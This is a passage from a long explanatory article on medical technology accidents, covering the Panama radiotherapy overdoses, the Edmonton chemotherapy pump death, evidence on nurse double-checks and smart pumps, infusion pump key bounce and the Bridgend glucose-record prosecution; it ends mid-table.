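When the IAEA team arrived on 26 May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died. The team judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of those deaths and that cancer had caused one. It had too little information to decide about the other two. The survivors' injuries were mostly to the bowel. The death toll rose for years.

| Date | Deaths among the 28 patients | Deaths attributed to radiation |
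|---|---|---|
| May–June 2001 | 8 | At least 5, probably |
| May 2002 | 17 | 13, from rectal complications |
| June 2004 | 21 | 17 |
| August 2005 | 23 | At least 18 |

PAHO's figure of 56 patients covers everyone whose shielding blocks the physicists had traced as a single outline. Borrás reviewed 530 charts and found that the institute had treated 478 cancer patients between 1 August 2000 and 2 March 2001. Of these, 153 had cancers of the cervix, endometrium, uterus, prostate or rectum, and 56 of the 153 had shielding blocks. For half of the 56, the physicists had by chance traced both loops in the same direction. These 28 were the overexposed patients, whose doses were 10 to 105 percent too high, with an average of 65 percent. For the other 28, the loops ran in opposite directions and the average error was 6 percent. Only 11 of the 56 received a dose within the accepted tolerance of 5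 percent.

One of the 28 patients left the institute after six sessions and finished his treatment at a private clinic, so the IAEA team considered him at low risk. Borrás later found that the clinic's physicist, who also worked at the institute, had taken the institute's treatment time and adjusted it only for the different strength of the clinic's cobalt source. The clinic's treatment time therefore contained the same error, and the man received 93 gray instead of 65.

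### What the second signature covered

After the software calculated a treatment time, a physicist copied it from the printout into the patient's chart. A second physicist compared the chart with the prescription and the printout, and signed it. This procedure could catch copying errors but not a wrong number on the printout, because both physicists used the printout as their reference.

In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists reread the charts and found nothing wrong, because they assumed the calculated times were correct. More patients had similar symptoms in December. The physicists began searching for the cause in February and found it in March, after three patients had died. The institute then confirmed the error by irradiating a water phantom, a tank of water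 that stands in for the body, and measuring the dose.

Outside checks had missed the problem too. In August 2000 the institute took part in a postal audit, in which the IAEA measures the dose on small detectors that a hospital has irradiated, and the result was within tolerance. In February 2001, while the institute was still overdosing patients, visiting auditors tested the planning software on a phantom with one shielding block and measured doses within 2.1 percent of the prescription. Nobody had written down the new way of tracing blocks or told the auditors about it, so they did not test it. Both audits measured dose independently of the software's output, but only for ordinary treatments, which the software calculated correctly.

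### A manual check of one patient's plan

A manual calculation needs only the chart and some standard tables. For each field:

dose = dose rate × output factor × depth dose × tray factor × time

The dose rate is the speed at which the machine delivers radiation just under the skin in a standard field. In September 2000 it was 1.83 gray per minute. The output factor corrects for the size of the field, and the depth dose is the fraction of the dose that reaches the tumour. The tray factor, 0.982 here, corrects for the radiation absorbed by the tray that holds the blocks.

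The figures below come from the IAEA team and are for a woman with cervical cancer, whom the institute treated from four sides at each session. The last column applies the formula to the treatment times in her chart.

| Field | Output factor | Depth dose | Time in the chart (minutes) | Dose at the tumour (gray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.05 | 0.45 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Back | 1.05 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
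| Right | 1.01 | 0.27 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| Left | 1.01 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Total | | | | 4.09 |

The IAEA's total is 4.07 gray rather than 4.09, presumably because of rounding. According to Borrás, the institute's oncologists prescribed 1.8 to 2 gray per session, so this woman was getting at least twice her prescribed dose. Since dose is proportional to time, the front field should have lasted about 1.53 × 2 ÷ 4.09 = 0.75 minutes instead of 1.53. That agrees with the times on the charts of ten other pelvic patients the team spot-checked, which were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 minutes.

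She received a total of 81 gray from external beams. Healthy tissue repairs itself less well after large doses, so the team estimated that the late damage would match that from 108 gray given in ordinary sessions. When the doctors examined her, she had anaemia and constant diarrhoea with bleeding, and had lost about 15 kg.

PAHO's physicists showed that such a check worked without access to the software. In March 2001, they used a copy of one dead patient's chart to calculate by hand that he had received 94 gray instead of 40. The experts from Houston checked two of the cases another way, by running the plans through a second planning system, and also confirmed the error.

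Checking plans by hand would not have overwhelmed the department. The institute treated 70 to 80 people a day, but a plan needs checking only when it is made or changed, and the 478 patients of those seven months come to about 16 new patients a week. The physicists had many other duties, but four short multiplications per plan would have added little work.

### Measuring the dose on the patient

A manual calculation is independent of the planning software but relies on the machine's dose rate. In Costa Rica in 1996, a physicist calibrating a cobalt machine misread decimal fractions of a minute as seconds, and his hospital overdosed 114 patients. Anyone who had checked the patients' plans by hand using his dose-rate charts would have carried the same error into the check.

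In vivo dosimetry avoids this problem by measuring the dose during treatment, with small solid-state detectors on the patient's body. It can reveal a wrong calibration as well as a wrong plan, but only once the beam is on. That would have been too late for a Therac-25 patient. The Panamanian patients, however, received their overdoses over several weeks, so a reading of 4 gray instead of 2 at the first session would have left time to correct the rest.

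The IAEA team called in vivo dosimetry desirable and thought even small departments could introduce it, but did not call it essential. Hospitals must buy and calibrate the detectors and, most importantly, train people to use them, which the team considered difficult in some countries. The team treated checking the software's results by hand as a basic requirement. These judgements date from 2001 and do not show how many hospitals use either method today.

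### How much the physicists could have been expected to notice

The institute's physicists had the knowledge and equipment to find the error. After Multidata installed the software in 1993, they had compared its treatment times with manual calculations for typical cases. Multidata also instructed users in its manual, in capital letters, to "verify the results obtained through independent means". When the physicists changed the method of entry in August 2000, they could have entered one four-block field both ways and compared the times, but they did not, and they did not ask Multidata for advice.

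But such a comparison might have falsely reassured them. Nobody had written the shortcut down, so the physicists sometimes traced the second loop in one direction and sometimes in the other. If the tester had happened to trace the two loops in opposite directions, the new method would have passed. Only checking every plan would have reliably caught the error.

The manual made the mistake easier. Borrás writes that the physicists violated its instructions to trace one block at a time, but the IAEA team read the same manual and found no instructions on how to trace the outlines. Users had to infer the rule from a separate section on computational methods, which described each block as a separate outline. That section also stated that the calculation was the same whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise, so a physicist who had read it carefully would have had less reason to suspect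 that direction mattered.

The staff also had some reason to trust the software. In a 1999 audit, visiting experts recalculated the treatment times for a random selection of patients by hand, and their results were within 1 percent of the software's. The department was under strain, treating patients on one cobalt machine from six in the morning until nine at night. The physicists' charts were in one hospital and the clinical records in another, so the people who knew the treatment times seldom saw the patients' reactions.

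It was reasonable to expect the physicists to check the calculated times, and the manual's disclaimer does not seem unfair, since its readers were trained to do the arithmetic. But the check was routinely missing for everyone, which was a failure of management as much as of individuals. Panama's regulator had been asking the institute for its quality assurance procedures since 1997 and had not yet authorised the radiotherapy department. It began disciplinary proceedings against the institute in October 2000, after the overdoses had started.

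The design was still at fault. If the software had warned users about a double loop or rejected one, it would have protected all 28 patients whether or not anyone did the arithmetic.

### What the IAEA asked of hospitals and of manufacturers

The IAEA team addressed most of its recommendations to hospitals. It said they should include planning software in their quality assurance and verify its treatment times by manual calculation. They should put any change of procedure in writing and formally test it before use, and staff should consult the manufacturer about anything the instructions do not cover. If patients react unexpectedly, the hospital should recalculate the dose by hand and measure it on a phantom. The team held hospital managers responsible for setting up this system and making sure it works.

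Manufacturers should test their software until it is "as foolproof as possible". Their instructions should lead the user through every permitted step, and a warning should appear both in the manual and on the screen if the user departs from them.

The advice to manufacturers applied to more than one company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Treatment Planning System Errors Result in Deaths of Overseas Radiation Therapy Patients* (2001) reviewed American reports of wrongly delivered treatments since 1990. Data entry errors caused most of those involving planning systems or other computer-driven devices. But in some cases the software filled in a value that the user had not supplied, and in one, pressing the enter key twice doubled a setting.

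### The trial in Panama City

Borrás identifies the three defendants as physicists. Newspapers called them technicians, which is misleading because the department's physicists planned the treatments and its technicians ran the machine. The IAEA's staff list for the department has two medical physicists, a physics assistant (also called a dosimetrist) and four radiotherapy technicians, while Borrás counts three medical physicists.

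The trial began on 18 May 2004, and the prosecutor sought convictions for second-degree murder. Channel Insider, a technology news site, reported his argument that the defendants could be responsible for "introducing changes into the software". According to the IAEA, they had changed only how they entered data. Baseline, a technology magazine that followed the case, cited the newspaper *La Prensa* in reporting that the defendants were charged with modifying the treatment procedure without authorisation. This version is closer to what happened, although the change began with an oncologist's request.

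In November 2004 the court convicted Olivia Saldaña González and Alexis Concepción Alveo González and sentenced each to four years in prison. It acquitted Alvaro Aurelio Mejía Rodriguez. According to Baseline, the convictions were for involuntary manslaughter and concerned 12 patients, and the court found "imprudence" in how the two had calculated the doses. Borrás reports that the court also barred them from their profession for seven years, while Baseline reports at least four. Both appealed. *La Prensa* reported that only four people in Panama were qualified for the work, including the three defendants.

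Saldaña González had told Baseline earlier that year that she was looking for a way to plan for five blocks with software designed for four. The magazine's cover story, *We Did Nothing Wrong*, attributed the overdoses partly to the program's limitations. But after the verdict, Mick Conley, Multidata's general business manager, said that he thought the physicists "were negligent" and that an American court would have treated them the same way.

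Prosecutors did not charge the institute or any of its five oncologists. In Costa Rica, too, a court had sent the physicist to prison, for six years. Borrás objects to this pattern and points out that international safety standards make the practitioner who prescribes or delivers a medical exposure responsible for it. As a physicist she has a stake in the question, but the standards do support her.

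### American action against Multidata

The FDA had approved Multidata's planning software in 1997, and it sent examiners to the company as soon as it learned of the overdoses. According to Borrás, the examiners found that Multidata had received at least six complaints about calculation errors with certain shapes of block and had failed to identify the cause in its code. They also found that the company lacked proper procedures for controlling the software's design and investigating complaints, and that even the latest version could make the same error. The FDA forced Multidata to warn all its customers, which it did in June and August 2001.

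These findings weaken Conley's account considerably. The physicists may have been negligent, but the company had known of similar errors and had not established their cause. The findings do not show how many of the complaints reached Multidata before August 2000, so it is unclear whether a prompt investigation would have prevented the accident.

The Gray Sheet's *Multidata Consent Decree Announcement Spotlights Public Safety Concerns* (2003) reported that in May 2003 the FDA sought an injunction to stop Multidata from making or marketing its devices until it complied with the rules. The case ended in a consent decree, a court order that the company accepted. The trade columnist Dickinson wrote that the FDA cited the overdoses of the 28 patients as its reason. So the American regulator acted against the manufacturer over the same accident for which a Panamanian court imprisoned the users,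 though the regulator was enforcing manufacturing rules and the court was judging individual conduct.

The patients had less success against the company. A Missouri court dismissed their lawsuit because it belonged in Panama, but left them free to try again there. A Panamanian court dismissed another because they had sued in two countries at once.

Multidata stayed under the decree for thirteen years. In 2016 the FDA found that the company had been distributing devices, including water phantom systems, in violation of the decree, and ordered it to stop. FDA's *Discontinue Use of Multidata Systems International Corp. Radiation Therapy Devices* (2016), a letter to radiotherapy staff, said the company had sold at least two devices without submitting them for review. AuntMinnie's *FDA: Discontinue use of Multidata RT devices* reported that Multidata was by then closing down, and that its website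 gave the founder's death as the reason.

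## Edmonton, 2006: a chemotherapy pump set 24 times too fast after two nurses checked it

A chemotherapy pump at the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton, Canada, ran 24 times too fast even though two nurses had each calculated the rate. In Panama, nobody had done the arithmetic that would have exposed the error.

The patient was Denise Melanson, a 43-year-old teacher's assistant with an advanced but treatable cancer of the nasal passage. On 31 July 2006 she received cisplatin at the clinic, then left with a portable pump and a bag containing 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, which should have lasted four days but ran out in four hours. Early that evening she heard the pump beeping, found the bag empty and went back to the hospital. Fluorouracil had no antidote, and the physician on call said nothing could be done. She felt well for two days, but died on 22 August from the effects of the overdose.

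The Alberta Cancer Board, the provincial authority responsible for the institute, asked the non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Canada to investigate. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) draws on staff interviews, the patient's chart and a three-day visit, and is the main source for what follows.

### The missing division by 24

The pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour, but the doctor's order gave only the total dose and the number of days. The nurse had to calculate the rate, knowing that each millilitre contained 45.57 mg of the drug:

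- 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg per day
- 1,312.5 mg ÷ 24 hours = 54.7 mg per hour
- 54.7 mg ÷ 45.57 mg per mL = 1.2 mL per hour

She left out the second step and divided 1,312.5 by 45.57 to get 28.8. That is the correct rate in millilitres per day, but she entered it as millilitres per hour.

She also compared her answer, 28.8, with the pharmacy's label on the bag. The label prominently showed 28.8 as the rate per 24 hours, followed by the hourly rate, 1.2, in parentheses, so the comparison made her wrong answer look right. If the label had shown only the hourly rate, her answer would not have matched it. The pharmacy staff did not know how nurses programmed the pump, and had based the label on their reading of legal requirements and professional guidelines.

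The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day infusion of fluorouracil. A rate of 28.8 mL per hour did not look odd to her, because other infusions at the clinic ran at similar rates. She had another patient to look after and four more to disconnect from their pumps.

The nurse who made the error used the calculator on the computer, and the second nurse had none. Medical News Today wrongly reported in 2007 that the first nurse could not find one. A calculator could not have prevented her error anyway, because she had forgotten a step in the calculation.

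### What the second nurse checked

The first nurse asked for a "chemo check", and a second nurse stopped to do it on the way to another task. The second nurse did the calculation partly mentally and partly on scrap paper, confirmed the settings and locked the pump. ISMP Canada does not record the steps of the calculation, but the second nurse presumably either also forgot to divide by 24 or made a rough estimate and accepted the number on the pump.

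ISMP Canada concluded that the check was "not truly independent". Its definition of an independent check requires that the first person not tell the second what to expect. The pump and the label both already showed 28.8 when the second nurse picked up the pump. No procedure required the second nurse to write down a separate calculation before looking at either.

The value of a second check depends heavily on whether the two nurses' mistakes are related. Suppose each nurse misses 1 error in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1 error in 100. But if whatever misled the first nurse also misleads the second, the pair may miss almost as many errors as one nurse alone. The Edmonton label was likely to mislead both nurses in the same way.

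Both nurses then signed the medication record, which listed the correct total dose, 5,250 mg, but had no entry for the rate. Like the second signature in Panama, their signatures confirmed a number that was not in question.

A better check had already caught a different mistake in the same patient's order. The pharmacist made a calculation error when first reviewing the order, and the pharmacy printed a wrong label. A pharmacy technician noticed because the pharmacist's figure for the volume of drug differed from the computer's. The computer had calculated its figure from the order, without using the pharmacist's answer.

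After the accident, the institute added a brightly coloured label with the figures for programming the pump. Three months later, an investigator watched a nurse set up a fluorouracil infusion there. A colleague did the second check by comparing the saved program with the old white label, apparently without reading the new one. This was a single observation, but the check was evidently still not independent, even after a death in the same unit.

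### What the pump could detect

The pump, an Abbott AIM Plus, ran at the rate the nurse had entered. The next morning she and the unit manager read its history, which showed the wrong rate. That rate matched her own calculation, so nobody had to ask whether a key had registered twice.

The pump had no drug-specific dose limits, so it accepted a rate of 28.8 mL per hour instead of the intended 1.2. A general limit on speed would not have helped, because 28.8 was normal for other drugs. To reject the rate, the pump would have needed input identifying the drug as fluorouracil.

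A statement of how long the infusion would last would have required much less. The nurse had to enter the total volume as well as the rate, so the pump already held both numbers. The dose and concentration imply a volume of about 115 mL:

- at 1.2 mL per hour, 115 ÷ 1.2 = 96 hours, or four days
- at 28.8 mL per hour, 115 ÷ 28.8 = 4 hours

ISMP Canada puts the volume at about 130 mL, which would run out in about four and a half hours at 28.8 mL per hour. A duration that short would have looked wrong to a nurse who was about to tell her patient to come back in four days. But the pump's review screens only repeated the entries, so rereading them could only confirm that she had typed 28.8. ISMP Canada asked manufacturers to add the duration to the display.

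The menus made the task harder. The option for millilitres per hour was labelled only "mL", "container size" meant the volume to be infused, and the up arrow also entered the decimal point.

### A two-hour test with six nurses

In November 2006 a human factors engineer, who studies how people use equipment, tested the pump and a copy of the label with six nurses at a cancer clinic in Ontario. They completed five sessions because one nurse was called away and another finished for her, so some later accounts give five participants and others six. Four of the six were advanced practice nurses or educators. None had used this model, though they had used similar ones. They worked in an office with a calculator, pen and paper, and the engineer gave hints when they got stuck.

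| Session | How the nurse entered the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Entered 1.2 mL per hour correctly |
| 2 | Chose the menu for milligrams, typed 28.8 mg per hour, noticed and changed it to 54.6 |
| 3 | Tried to enter 1.2 as milligrams per hour, which the pump rejected because it was below 5 |
| 4 (two nurses) | Chose the right menu but failed three times to enter the decimal point in 1.2 |
| 5 | Entered 28.8 mL per hour and did not notice |

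ISMP Canada counts sessions 2, 3 and 5 as incorrect entries. The rejection in session 3 shows that the pump could block a number, but its minimum was probably based on the slowest flow it could deliver, not on the drug.

The fifth nurse made the same error as the nurse in Edmonton. An assistant playing the checking nurse asked her to confirm the rate, and she did. The engineer then asked whether 28.8 mL per hour made sense for about 130 mL over four days, and she said yes. She was shaken when she learned the true rate. Her answer suggests that telling nurses to make a rough estimate, which ISMP Canada also recommended, is less reliable than having the pump do the division.

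Five sessions are too few to establish how often nurses make this error. One failure in five gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 72 percent for the true rate. The nurses' unfamiliarity with the pump probably raised the rate. The test used only one label and one pump, so it cannot separate their effects.

Five sessions can show that the error was not a freak event. If nurses in these conditions entered 28.8 mL per hour only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in five sessions would be about 0.5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵). An experienced nurse with a calculator and no other patients made the mistake, so inattention in a busy clinic is not enough to explain it.

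Acharya, Thimbleby and Oladimeji argue in *Human Computer Interaction and medical devices* that the manufacturer could have run such a test before selling the pump, and that hospitals could do so before buying one. They say the test took four hours, but the appendix to the analysis gives only two, from 1 pm to 3 pm, which strengthens their point about the cost.

### A fatal dose in one bag

ISMP Canada ranks 16 causes of the overdose by priority. The first is that the chemotherapy order did not state a rate. The label is third, the pump's lack of safeguards fifth, and the weak second check sixth. The treatment protocol, which put four days of high-dose fluorouracil in one bag, is only fifteenth.

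That ranking seems too low. Medical News Today's writer wondered why anyone would give a patient a fatal dose in a single bag, and the arithmetic supports her concern. A one-day bag would have held 1,312.5 mg. At the wrong rate it would have emptied in an hour, and the patient would have received a quarter of the drug before the pump beeped. She might or might not have survived that dose. Daily bags would also have to be changed, which creates more chances for error.

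Like the operators of the Therac-25, the Edmonton nurses did not know that similar accidents had happened elsewhere. Knowing this would have made a strange number look dangerous. ISMP Canada searched 231 incident reports and found seven similar deaths, most of them since 2000, and one patient who survived. The survivor's pump had run at 48 mL per hour instead of 2, also 24 times too fast. In another case, staff had entered 83.3 mL per hour instead of 83.3 mg.

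### How the nurses were treated

The published analysis names neither nurse and does not say whether either faced discipline. It reports that the first nurse wanted to call the patient to apologise, and that the patient sent back a message telling her "not to worry about it". *Tragic Death Restores Some Faith* (Chapman, 2007) reports that the hospital and the family reached a confidential settlement. Chapman was a friend of both the family's lawyer and the Cancer Board's vice president, so his praise for everyone involved deserves some scepticism.

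The analysis was not meant to judge the nurses, so it does not clear them of blame. Its method assumes that anyone in the same circumstances would have produced the same outcome. The Ontario test contradicts this, since four of the five sessions did not end with the pump set to 28.8 mL per hour. A more defensible claim is that the label and pump would sooner or later have led a competent nurse to make a mistake.

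Nurses in Boston fared worse after a similar confusion between a total dose and a daily one. In November 1994, two patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute received the full four-day dose of their drugs on each of four days, and one of them, Betsy Lehman, died. The error was in the doctors' orders. *Chemotherapy review focus on ordering and administration* reports that in January 1999 the Massachusetts nursing board announced action against 18 nurses involved in the patients' care. By then, two had signed consent agreements over their part in signing off on the mistaken orders, so they were held responsible for the doctors' error because they were supposed to check for it.

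### Whether two people catch more than one

Hospitals around the world require two nurses to check high-risk drugs, but there is surprisingly little evidence that this prevents errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. If the second nurse caused the difference, the extra check prevented one error in about 1,160 doses, and the researchers doubted that this mattered clinically.

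A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

The largest set of observations comes from an Australian children's hospital, where researchers watched nurses give 5,140 doses. According to the Partnership Centre for Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them. In 92.5 percent of those cases, the first nurse shared information that could have influenced the second, which researchers call a "primed" check. Nurses checked independently in only about 1 percent. The researchers found no significant association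 between double-checking and errors.

In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the researchers argue against mandatory double-checking, but they limit their claim to checks as nurses perform them in practice. That limit matters because only about 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1 percent, were checked independently, which is far too few to show whether independent checks work. The study is good evidence against relying on the kind of check done in Edmonton, but it provides little evidence about checks in which a second nurse calculates the rate from the order before seeing the pump.

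Simulations give somewhat more support to double-checking. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulated case and found that pairs of nurses caught more of them than single nurses did, though many still went unnoticed. Hospitals had required independent double-checking for years by March 2026, when the introduction to another simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection*, stated that no empirical evidence showed it to be more effective than a single nurse's check.

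Getting staff to do a full double check is difficult. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, and only 48 percent checked the dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. The Edmonton nurses faced at least the first two.

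A second check also takes a nurse away from other patients. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year English research programme that will test whether hospitals can safely go back to a single check for some medicines. The programme includes a trial in which groups of staff or wards adopt the change at different times. Its results should be more useful than another survey of whether nurses do the second check.

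### Dose limits in pumps

A "smart" pump contains a drug library, which lists the doses the hospital considers acceptable for each drug. The nurse selects the drug, and the pump compares her entry with the list. A soft limit produces a warning that she can override, while a hard limit blocks the entry. For the Edmonton infusion, even a hard limit at five times the usual hourly dose would have blocked an entry 24 times too high, though it would have allowed one that was double the usual dose.

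Choosing the limits is difficult because, as ISMP Canada noted, chemotherapy doses depend on the patient and the treatment plan, so no single maximum for a drug fits everyone. A limit loose enough for a high-dose plan may miss an overdose for a patient on a low-dose one. A tight limit will trigger warnings for correct doses, giving nurses the same reason to dismiss them that the Therac-25's operators had for pressing "P".

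One neonatal intensive care unit reviewed its own errors for guidance before it introduced limits. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 reports and identified the mechanism in 11. Six were misplaced decimal points, five of which led to an infusion ten times too fast. A well-chosen limit should catch most errors of that size, but it would miss some of the other errors, such as a nurse pausing the wrong infusion.

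The protection also disappears if the nurse does not select a drug from the library. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in up to 60 percent of infusions, and failure to use the drug library was among the main ones. The evidence that changes of this kind reduce errors is mixed. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* reviewed nine projects and experiments on infusion rates, and only three showed that the intervention reduced errors.

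Portable smart pumps for chemotherapy were not available to the Alberta Cancer Board in 2007. The institute first responded by keeping patients at the clinic for an hour after the infusion began, so that a nurse could check the order and settings a third time. If a pump was running 24 times too fast, the patient would have received a full day's dose by then. The level in the bag would have been a better clue than the settings, since about 29 mL would have drained from it instead of 1.2 mL.

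Dobish, Greenall and Hyland (2007), in *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, report that the board then removed the 24-hour rate from its labels and decided to use elastomeric pumps for all fluorouracil treatments. These pumps squeeze the drug out of a balloon at a fixed rate, so there is nothing to program, but staff still have to pick the right one. In one of the earlier deaths, in 2000, staff put the drug in an elastomeric pump that ran at 175 mL per hour instead of 2.

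## Device records used as evidence against nurses

In Edmonton, the rate in the pump's history matched the nurse's own calculation, so investigators had good reason to believe both. Often nobody can confirm a machine's record, and it becomes the main evidence of what the operator did. A fault in the machine can then look like a nurse's mistake, or even a crime. This can happen when an infusion pump registers one key press as two. At a hospital in Wales, gaps in a database led to criminal charges.

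### One key press registered as two

When somebody presses a button, its electrical contacts usually bounce before they settle, perhaps 100 times in a millisecond. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist at Swansea University, explains in the IT professionals' magazine ITNOW (2018) that a device can filter out the extra contacts with electronics or, more cheaply, with software. If the programmer gets the software wrong, one press can enter two digits, a fault called key bounce.

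In Thimbleby's example, a patient was meant to receive oxytocin at 36 mL per hour, but the 6 key bounced, registering twice, and the pump ran at 366. He gives no source for the case, though Patient Safety Solutions' *Infusion Pump Problems* (2019) credits the same two numbers to a 2006 publication by ISMP Canada, without naming the drug. Neither account describes what happened to the patient.

An extra digit before the decimal point makes the rate roughly ten times too high:

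| Intended rate (mL per hour) | Key that bounced | Registered rate (mL per hour) | Registered ÷ intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | 366 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 2 | 225 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 4.8 | 4 | 44.8 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 44 | 11.0 |

The second row comes from a hospital's report about the sedative propofol, and the last three are examples the FDA used to explain the fault. If the 8 in 4.8 registered twice instead, the rate would be 4.88, which hardly matters.

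The pump's log stores the number that the software registered, not the movements of the nurse's finger. Suppose the prescription is for 36 and the log shows 366. The nurse may have pressed the 6 twice by mistake, or she may have pressed it once and the key bounced, registering a second 6. The log fits both explanations equally well, so to choose between them an investigator would have to know how often keys on this model bounce and how often nurses press a key twice.

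A nurse may not know whether she or the pump caused a wrong entry. In the propofol case, the nurse thought she had held the 2 key down too long, but she could not reproduce the error when she tested the pump. Drug Topics' *Beware double key bounce errors* reports the explanation from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit. Hospitals could make the pump register one press twice only by pressing a key softly or partway, as a nurse might when she reaches for the keypad from an odd angle. Long, firm presses like hers did not cause the fault, so a quick bedside test can miss it. On two pumps from another manufacturer, Sigma, one hospital produced the fault in up to 20 percent of attempts with shallow presses.

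Key bounce can be noticed before the infusion starts, because the extra digit appears on the screen and the pump normally beeps once for each digit. A nurse who starts the pump at 366 has therefore missed a visible error, whether the key bounced or she typed the wrong number. But ISMP warned that noise can hide the extra beep, and some staff reported overlooking the extra digit because they saw the number they expected. Failing to notice a pump fault is also different from typing the wrong dose, and a log that records only the final number does not show which happened.

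### Timing each contact

Investigators could usually tell whether a nurse pressed a key twice or the keypad registered one press twice if the log recorded when each contact closed and opened, before the software interpreted the signals. People's fastest tapping is roughly six or seven taps a second, or about 150 milliseconds between taps. If the log showed two 6s 10 milliseconds apart, the keypad would be the likely cause.

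Longer gaps would be harder to interpret, because the hospitals reproduced the fault by holding a key partly down, and some bounces produced that way may be further apart than ordinary ones. Somebody would have to test the model with soft presses to find out. The log should also record how long the pump displayed 366 before the nurse started it and whether she corrected any other digits, since both bear on how carefully she checked the screen.

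Thimbleby warns that prosecutors would probably send a suspect pump for testing to its manufacturer, which has a conflict of interest, and that a nurse facing a manslaughter charge might accept a plea bargain because of the pump's log. He cites no case in which key bounce led to a conviction, but he mentions a nurse who went on trial after giving a patient 100 mL instead of 10 mL. The court heard that no fault had been found in her pump, yet the hospital replaced all its pumps with "safer ones". Thimbleby infers from this that the old pumps contributed, but a cautious hospital might have replaced them anyway.

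### The recall of the Alaris SE pump

Thimbleby writes that the FDA sent the manufacturer, Cardinal Health, warning letters about key bounce before a recall of 150,000 pumps. The FDA's documents support most of his account. VA (2006), an alert to hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, includes the FDA's announcement that US Marshals had seized pumps at the company's San Diego factory on 25 August 2006. The FDA valued the seized pumps at more than $1.8 million, and Cardinal Health said there were about 1,300. The announcement also says that the FDA issued warning letters in August 1998 and October 1999 about violations of manufacturing rules, but it does not say that the letters mentioned key bounce.

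Thimbleby's figure of 150,000 pumps is slightly higher than the company's. According to BioSpace's *Cardinal Health, Inc. Suspends Production Of Alaris SE Infusion Pump*, about 140,000 had been distributed worldwide over 12 years.

The FDA's *Class 1 Recall* (2006) dates the recall to 10 August, five days before the company's letter to customers. The FDA called key bounce a "design defect" and put the recall in its most serious class, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death. Cardinal Health said it knew of no patient directly harmed by the fault.

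The pumps stayed in hospitals. In FDA's *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure*, the agency explained that removing them could have caused a shortage. It believed nurses could use them safely if they followed the company's instructions:

- stand squarely in front of the keypad
- count the beeps
- compare the screen with the prescription
- ask a colleague for an independent check of high-risk drugs
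- watch whether the fluid is dripping at the expected speed

The FDA admitted that this extra diligence was "not ideal" in a busy hospital. The company also sent warning labels for the pumps. *Human Error?*, a presentation from the American healthcare research agency AHRQ, reproduces their text, which begins "Key bounce malfunction may cause data entry errors."

Unlike the Therac-25's operators, these nurses had been told about the fault and had some way to detect it. But the label could make the log more damaging to them. If a pump ran at 366, an employer could now say that the nurse had ignored a printed warning, even if the keypad had added the extra 6. Asking nurses to verify every entry was a reasonable temporary measure, but the defect still had to be fixed.

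*Cardinal Health 303, Inc. Signs Consent Decree With FDA* (Kram, 2007) reported in February 2007 that Cardinal Health 303 had accepted a court order following the seizure and recall. MedTech Dive later reported that the order was still active and that the FDA had found the business in breach of it after an inspection in 2020.

### Missing blood glucose readings in Bridgend

Key bounce may put a digit in the record that the nurse did not enter. In Bridgend, prosecutors relied on the absence of readings from the record.

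Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh were nurses on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in 2012 and 2013. A stroke can disturb a patient's control of diabetes and make the symptoms harder for her to recognise, so nurses there had to test blood glucose regularly. They put a drop of blood on a strip in a handheld Abbott meter and wrote the result in the patient's paper notes.

Some results in the notes did not appear in the hospital's database or on the meters the police had seized. Prosecutors concluded that the nurses had invented them, and accused Cahill of doing so for six patients and Pugh for four. The charge was wilful neglect under the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

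*R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (Crowther, 2017) is the published text of the ruling Judge Crowther gave at Cardiff Crown Court on 14 October 2015, and it includes his reasons. *Misunderstanding IT* (Thimbleby, 2018) gives a longer account of the technical evidence. Thimbleby was an expert witness for the defence, and his criticism of the hospital and Abbott goes further than the ruling's.

Thimbleby reports that the investigation involved about 70 nurses. He argues that so many similar discrepancies should have suggested a common cause, such as a computer fault. The prosecution thought the nurses were acting together. A shared bad habit could also explain the discrepancies, so the number of nurses does not prove a computer fault, but it was a good reason to examine the computers. According to Thimbleby, the police compared around 150,000 test records with the paper notes and considered whether nurses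 had copied numbers wrongly, but never whether the equipment was at fault.

### From the meter to the patient's electronic record

A nurse scanned her staff card to identify herself to the meter, then scanned the patient's barcode. The meter stored its results until somebody placed it in a dock, then sent them to the hospital's computers, which sorted them. Results in the expected form went to Abbott's database, PrecisionWeb, and the others went to a "reject" folder. Another program passed the accepted results to the patients' electronic records.

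A genuine reading could fail to appear at several points:

| Stage | How a reading could go missing |
|---|---|
| Taking the test | If a nurse removed the strip too early, the meter shut down, probably without storing a result |
| Storing it on the meter | The memory held about 2,000 readings, but the database showed that some meters had done nearly 5,000 tests |
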